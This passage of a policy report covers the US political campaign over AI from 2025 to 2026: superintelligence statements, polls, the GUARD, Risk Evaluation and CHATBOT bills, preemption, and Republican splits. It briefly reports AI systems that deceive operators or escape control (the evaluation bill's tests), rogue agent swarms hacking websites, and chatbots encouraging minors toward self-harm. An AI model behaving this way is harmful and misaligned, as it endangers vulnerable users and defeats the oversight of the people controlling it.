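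More than 2,000 people had signed the statement when The Daily Beast reported its launch, and the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the total at almost 65,000 by the end of the month. By June 2026, the institute's index of open letters listed 134,015 signatures. The statement's own page shows 71,390, which is probably an older count.

The institute released its own poll of American adults on the same day. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent thought developers should go ahead only after confirmation that they could make it safe and keep it under control. Just 5 percent favoured unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, said that "95% of Americans don't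 want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5 percent, which would include people who want fast development with some rules. The 64 percent in the first two groups, still a clear majority, is a better measure of support for the statement.

### Children enter the safety movement's programme

The institute's next joint text gave children much more room. In late January 2026 it brought church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and MAGA broadcasters to New Orleans to settle a set of shared principles. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed on 4 March, with 33 of them. One repeats the Superintelligence Statement almost word for word. Several others could have come out of Hawley's hearing:

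- Companies must not exploit children through AI that creates emotional attachment.
- Developers must test chatbots before release, as drug makers test drugs, for effects such as increased suicidal thinking.
- Executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children should face criminal penalties.

Bannon and Beck signed again, and this time Allen certainly did, for his group Humans First. Megan Garcia also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. The institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, connected their concerns much as Hawley does. In *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), he said companies had already rushed out systems that "have harmed children" and were now "poised to wreak havoc on the economy". Like Hawley, he still needs to explain how the harm to children bears on job losses.

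A second poll came with the declaration. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The headline result, 80 percent to 10, came from a choice between two packages. One combined human control with protected children, strong privacy and accountable companies. The other offered fast progress, few heavy rules and markets deciding what works. Respondents could not choose child protection without the rest of the first package, so the result is weak evidence of support for any single policy.

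The questions about individual principles are more useful. Seventy-seven percent agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Sixty-nine percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, and only 9 percent disagreed. The questions used the sponsors' own wording, which tends to raise agreement, but the results suggest that a safety group loses no support by talking about children first.

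In March 2026 the institute began working with Ron DeSantis's administration in Florida on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI, aimed at dangerous companion apps. It also committed up to $8 million to an advertising campaign in five states.

In May the cooperation returned to frontier AI. Bannon, Steinhauser and the conservative activist Amy Kremer were among more than 60 Trump allies who signed a letter asking the president to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. "This letter takes us next level," Bannon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The request put them at odds with the White House, where even officials who liked the idea of testing had backed away from government approval.

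An event that September brought Bannon together with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, who had also opposed the moratorium. They shared the alarm that Barrett reported, but it is harder for them to agree on a remedy. The plan Bannon signed in May would let Trump's administration decide which models reached the public, and Sanders, who opposes that administration, has reason to hesitate before giving it that power. Bannon's complaint is also nationalist, as his doubts about the loyalty of Silicon Valley's engineers showed. The American labour movement had already distanced itself from the joint programme in March, when the AFL-CIO's technology institute endorsed the "spirit" of the declaration but attached its own demands, starting with stronger labour rights and more collective bargaining.

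### Do the new allies fear the same thing?

The alliance gives the safety groups influence with Republicans, who control Congress and the White House. The moratorium would have survived if every Republican senator had supported it, and Bannon could reach those senators' voters within an hour, which no research institute can do. In return, the populists get lawyers who can find a flaw in a clause overnight and scientists whose warnings are harder to dismiss than a podcaster's. Bannon also gets a victory over the tech right. He called the Senate vote "our Lexington and Concord against AI", after the first battles of the American Revolution.

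Within days of the vote, Transformer doubted that the safety movement had won much. Blackburn had been willing to compromise when she thought the moratorium would spare child-safety laws, and many of the groups opposing it cared mainly about harms already happening. Transformer thought a moratorium covering only laws against extreme risks would probably have passed. Its view is somewhat more credible because the Future of Life Institute helps fund its publisher, which gave it an incentive to present the vote as a victory for the movement.

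Nobody can test that bet, but it looks right about Blackburn and less so about Bannon, who later signed a statement on superintelligence that didn't address child safety, and then a letter calling for new models to require government approval. Greene, too, had objected that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" over the coming decade, which is close to what a safety researcher would say.

Bannon's fear still differs from the safety advocates'. After the moratorium fell, he told Nguyen that he was not against AI, only against "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people", and named Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and the White House adviser David Sacks. He was objecting to who controls AI, while many safety researchers worry that nobody will control it, however patriotic or well-meaning the developer. If that were his only objection, he might accept a superintelligence project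 run by people he trusted, but the statement he signed in October makes no exception for one.

Some critics of the industry reject the safety movement's central fear. The investor Roger McNamee told Woolf that a system applying statistics to stored data cannot pose an existential risk, unless it puts so many people out of work that it causes a revolution. He thinks companies talk up the danger to raise money. But knowing that a system applies statistics to stored data isn't enough to determine what it can do, and the warnings could be true even if they help companies raise money.

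Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI treats the mixture of motives as normal. She told Woolf that the movement has "two big buckets" of concern, one for harms happening now and one for long-term and existential risks. Coalitions in Congress often work like that, and the senators who removed the moratorium didn't need to agree on why. The alliance is most likely to split when an opponent offers to satisfy only one group. Cruz's compromise was such an offer, and it failed because of a few badly chosen words about burdens on AI systems. The alliance would find it much harder to survive a bill that actually protected state laws on children while overriding those on frontier AI.

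## What has the campaign changed in Congress and the Republican Party?

Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced two AI bills within a month of each other in autumn 2025. The GUARD Act would keep children away from AI companions, and the other bill would make developers of frontier AI submit to government testing. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on the testing bill. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, but their uneven progress gives a rough idea of how much more willing Congress is to protect children than to act on the rest of the populist case against AI.

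### What the two bills require

The GUARD Act (S. 3062) would ban AI companions for anyone under 18. The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction. The chatbot must also express persistent affection, respond to a user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a character that it presents as a sentient, fictional or social being. Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved, with more than a typed-in birth date, that they were an adult. They would also have to recheck users' ages periodically.

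Nearly all general chatbots would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are AI, and they could not claim to be human or to be licensed therapists. The bill would also create two crimes. A company would commit the first by offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors into suicide, self-injury or violence. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $250,000, as would each breach of the rules on age checks, disclosure and companions.

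The second bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold aimed at frontier AI. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Officials would look for signs that a system might escape control, deceive its operators, help foreign adversaries build weapons or badly damage the labour market. Developers who released a system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

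The bill sets no pass mark, however, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that had done badly in the tests. It leaves stricter rules for later, giving the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The department would also have to propose options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence looks likely. The bill does not mention children.

### How the committee narrowed the GUARD Act

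The Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text of the GUARD Act before approving it. Most of the changes narrowed the bill, but the fines went up.

| | Introduced, October 2025 | Reported to the Senate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | Users of nearly all general chatbots | Users of AI companions |
| Self-harm offence | Chatbots that encourage, promote or coerce suicide or self-injury, whatever the user's age | Chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors |
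| Sexual-content offence | Chatbots that pose a risk of soliciting minors | Chatbots that engage minors or supply them with such material |
| Reminder that the chatbot is AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Attorney general's powers | Subpoenas and any necessary regulations | Regulations within set limits |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Some press reports still give the old fine of $100,000, including The Record's account of the vote, *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

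The new limits on the attorney general matter most for the wider campaign. Regulations under the act may not address "the development, deployment, or general operation" of AI beyond the act's own subjects, so an administration could not use a law about AI companions to inspect frontier models or slow down automation. Senators wrote the bill so that any broader regulation Hawley hopes child safety will lead to would need another vote in Congress.

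The bill also gives parents no new right to sue, which is odd given how much trust Hawley puts in juries. The federal attorney general would enforce the companion ban, and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop violations. State laws at least as protective as the act would remain in force, which is consistent with Hawley's opposition to the 2025 moratorium.

### Why did only one of them move?

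The bills' subject matter is one explanation, but there are several others. The GUARD Act went to the Judiciary Committee, where Hawley, Blumenthal and several cosponsors sit. The evaluation bill went to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, the main Senate advocate of overriding state AI laws. The GUARD Act has 19 cosponsors, 13 Democrats and six Republicans, while the evaluation bill had only Blumenthal when Hawley introduced it. The bills would also place very different requirements on companies. A large AI company could stop offering romantic chatbots to teenagers and lose little, but the evaluation bill would cover its most valuable product and let the government demand a copy.

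Votes in Cruz's committee offer some evidence that a bill's subject still matters. In August 2026 the committee unanimously approved a bill on children's use of chatbots, a little over three months after the sponsors unveiled it. By then the evaluation bill had been pending for ten months. The comparison is imperfect because Cruz wrote the chatbot bill himself, but the vote shows that his committee was willing to approve some AI legislation.

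Hawley and Blumenthal don't seem to think that the deaths and injuries of children will be enough to pass the evaluation bill. Their September letter pressing congressional leaders for a vote relied on "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites, and said that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Those hacks are much more directly relevant to frontier AI than companion apps are. They didn't get a vote before the recess, as House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before the election.

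### Cruz's alternative

Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz unveiled the CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) two days before the Judiciary Committee voted on Hawley's bill. It would let children keep using chatbots under their parents' supervision. Companies would have to offer "family accounts" with controls set to the most protective level by default, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. They would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or materially assisting suicide.

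Under the CHATBOT Act, a company that knows a user is under 13 would have to require a family account, while teenagers would need a parent's consent (eWeek, *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*). A teenager's account outside a family account would stay locked at the strictest settings (Senate Commerce Committee summary, 2026). The bill would also ban targeted advertising to minors and order a National Science Foundation study of how chatbots affect children's mental health, relationships and social development, which could supply some of the evidence that lawsuits can't.

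The two bills would have treated the best-known cases differently. The GUARD Act would have required Character.AI to turn Sewell Setzer away, while the CHATBOT Act would have let him use it with his mother's permission and tighter settings. Adam Raine's case is less clear. The CHATBOT Act would plainly reach ChatGPT, because it covers public chatbots that can hold open-ended conversations. The GUARD Act's companion ban would reach it only if a court decided that ChatGPT had simulated a relationship while Adam confided in it. His parents' account of the chats fits that description, but such a ruling would be awkward for Hawley, who presents the bill as leaving ordinary tools alone.

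The weak point in Cruz's proposal is the word "knows". If a company's duties depend on knowing a user's age, they may not apply when a 12-year-old claims to be 25.

Several of Cruz's opponents from the moratorium fight support this bill. Its backers include two groups that campaign for AI safeguards, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, and two groups on the nationalist right, the American Principles Project and Citizens for Renewing America.

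### Speech, privacy and parents

Committee staff also gave a legal reason for Cruz's approach, telling Axios that they wanted a law the courts would not strike down under the First Amendment (*Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). Age checks burden adults who want to read or write lawful material without showing identification, and a ban would keep minors from conversations that are also mostly lawful. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic sites, but most of what a companion chatbot writes is not pornography.

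The GUARD Act seems to have been written with a court challenge in mind. The bill declares that protecting children from companions is "a compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use when they test restrictions on speech. If a court struck down one part of the law, the rest would stay in force.

Three days before the committee's vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that companies facing large fines "won't parse small distinctions" and would shut minors out. Other critics worried about the effect on homework help and customer service bots. The narrower text addresses some of these concerns by limiting age checks to companions and exempting chatbots that cannot respond outside a narrow purpose. It doesn't resolve them all, because a general assistant may turn into a companion mid-conversation, when a lonely user starts to confide in it. Its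 maker could then check everyone's age or train the assistant to back away when users are distressed, and the second choice might leave some teenagers worse off.

Privacy advocates object to collecting identity documents or financial data from everyone who uses a companion. The bill lets companies rely on age information that a bank, app store or operating system already holds. Companies must keep the data no longer than reasonably necessary and may not sell or share it. The bill requires only periodic age checks, although The Record reports that users would have to prove their age every time they talked to a companion. Repeated checks still increase the risk of a leak.

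Ambrose argues for parental controls over bans and age verification, and warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could produce a patchwork of laws that is hard to comply with and still fails children. The GUARD Act makes no exception for parents who consent. Hawley replied to this kind of objection when he introduced the bill, saying that Congress has "a moral duty to enact bright-line rules" (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, 2025, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*). Blumenthal added that companies could no longer be trusted to act on their own. Hawley also told Compact that withdrawing companions would "put power back in the hands of parents", and that he did not object to educational tools that children use at school under adult supervision.

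His reply is strongest for products built to imitate a boyfriend or girlfriend, since a parent cannot easily supervise an intimate conversation that runs for months. It is weaker for other products the definition might cover. The sponsors also overstated their statistics at the launch. Hawley said more than 70 percent of American children "are now using these AI products", apparently referring to Common Sense Media's figure for teenagers who had ever *tried* a companion. Chris Murphy, a Democratic cosponsor, went further, saying nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship".

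### Did the hearing close a chatbot to minors?

Hawley told Compact that a company had shut out minors after his hearing. He didn't name it, but the description fits Character.AI, which announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Teenagers could still use the app for other things, such as making videos and stories.

The announcement came six weeks after the hearing and one day after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act. The hearing could well have contributed, but Character.AI was also facing lawsuits from several families and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. The company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators. Hawley can fairly claim a share of the pressure, though the timing alone doesn't show that the company would have kept teenagers on without him.

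### Preemption returns, with an exception for children

The attempt to override state AI laws continued after the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025. House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn but gave up in early December. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome.

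The same order asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules, but told them to exempt state child-safety laws. Marsha Blackburn had sought the same exemption that summer. The campaign can reasonably count this as a gain for children. But it is a warning for anyone who wants states to regulate frontier AI, because the exemption removes the objection that did most to defeat the moratorium and leaves state frontier AI laws open to being overridden. Child safety and federal preemption can also be combined in one package. Blackburn's later proposal for a federal AI framework included the GUARD Act, and a senator who wanted that act's companion ban might accept federal rules on other matters to get it.

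Republican state officials have continued to resist federal preemption of state AI laws. Ron DeSantis called the attempt to strip states of their power over AI a subsidy to Big Tech, and in December 2025 he proposed a Florida law giving parents control over how their children use companion chatbots. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI, and the one that eight other states filed in October, rely on existing consumer law, so they can proceed while Congress debates. The suits also give Republican governors and prosecutors a practical reason to oppose preemption, whatever they think about superintelligence.

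### Trump calls the danger a hoax

In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI might threaten human survival. One senior Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction within a decade at about 10 percent. On 14 September, Trump called such fears a "HOAX" and compared them to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) connects the posts with a view already common among Trump's Silicon Valley allies. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

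The posts were a setback for Steve Bannon, who had signed the May letter asking Trump to require government approval of powerful models, because Trump was now telling his voters that these models posed no such danger.

Many Republicans in Congress publicly disagreed with Trump. More than a dozen told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about "The Terminator risk", meaning machines that no longer work for people. Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium in the budget bill, said the danger was "a real thing". Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a legitimate role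 in regulating AI. Johnson defended Trump, saying the president had only denied that everyone would be dead in ten years.

Hawley's campaign had helped make it safer for a Republican to criticise the industry, but it probably did not cause this break. The lawmakers were responding to warnings from AI researchers, and none of the remarks Raw Story reports is about children. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes some Republicans who distrust the companies but saw the talk of catastrophe as a money grab by the largest firms. A voter who thinks AI companies are greedy can easily agree with Hawley about chatbots and with Trump about extinction.

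### What Republican voters want

It is harder to tell which part of the case Republican voters care about. The Pew finding that 56 percent of Republicans feared too little regulation came from a general question, so it could reflect worry about children, jobs or anything else. The Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll asked about the issues separately, and agreement was eight points higher for protecting children from emotional exploitation than for prohibiting superintelligence. But the institute campaigns for both policies, and its figures are for likely voters as a whole, so a gap of that size is weak evidence of how Republican primary voters would rank the two.

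Data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, became the election issue. In a Gallup survey that May, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The figure covers all Americans, not just Republicans. Opponents' objections tend to be about electricity bills, water and noise, and would apply equally to data centres that didn't run AI.

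*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November. Newsweek classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published as AI "boosters" on its own scorecard. That count means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, especially as the party in Congress tends to favour data centres. Newsweek also counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio among the defeated boosters, although he had sponsored a bill to make technology companies pay for the power their data centres use.

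### The last weeks of the Republican majority

After the defeat, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to pass something before they lost control in January. His list included a national moratorium on building data centres, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). In February, he had sponsored a bill with Blumenthal to make data centres supply their own power. A moratorium goes much further, and puts him closer to Bernie Sanders than to most of his own party.

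Within days he returned to the issue of harm to children. On 16 November he and Richard Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing cases about minors harmed online into private arbitration, and the next day they held a hearing on the gaming platform Roblox. The bill addresses the problem that Jane Doe described at the 2025 hearing. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told the senators that letting families sue achieves nothing if a private arbitrator then decides their cases behind closed doors. Roblox replied that a company's legal position on arbitration is not a measure of its safety record.

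Another Hawley-Durbin bill had the best chance of becoming law before January. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Senators had put it into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The bill fits Hawley's belief in lawsuits better than the GUARD Act does, but because it concerns sexual abuse, it would do little for a family whose child died after discussing suicide with a chatbot.

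The GUARD Act was on the Senate's calendar by then, but no floor vote had been reported. The CHATBOT Act had also reached the floor, as part of a group of child-safety bills. The House had passed a weaker package in June. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called it "toothless". Bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before the new members arrive in January 2027, and their sponsors then have to start again.

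The change of majority could help Hawley's bills even though he will lose his subcommittee chairmanship. Most of the GUARD Act's cosponsors are Democrats, and Cruz will no longer control the committee where the evaluation bill is pending. But Durbin is retiring, and Trump can still veto any bill that reaches him. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.
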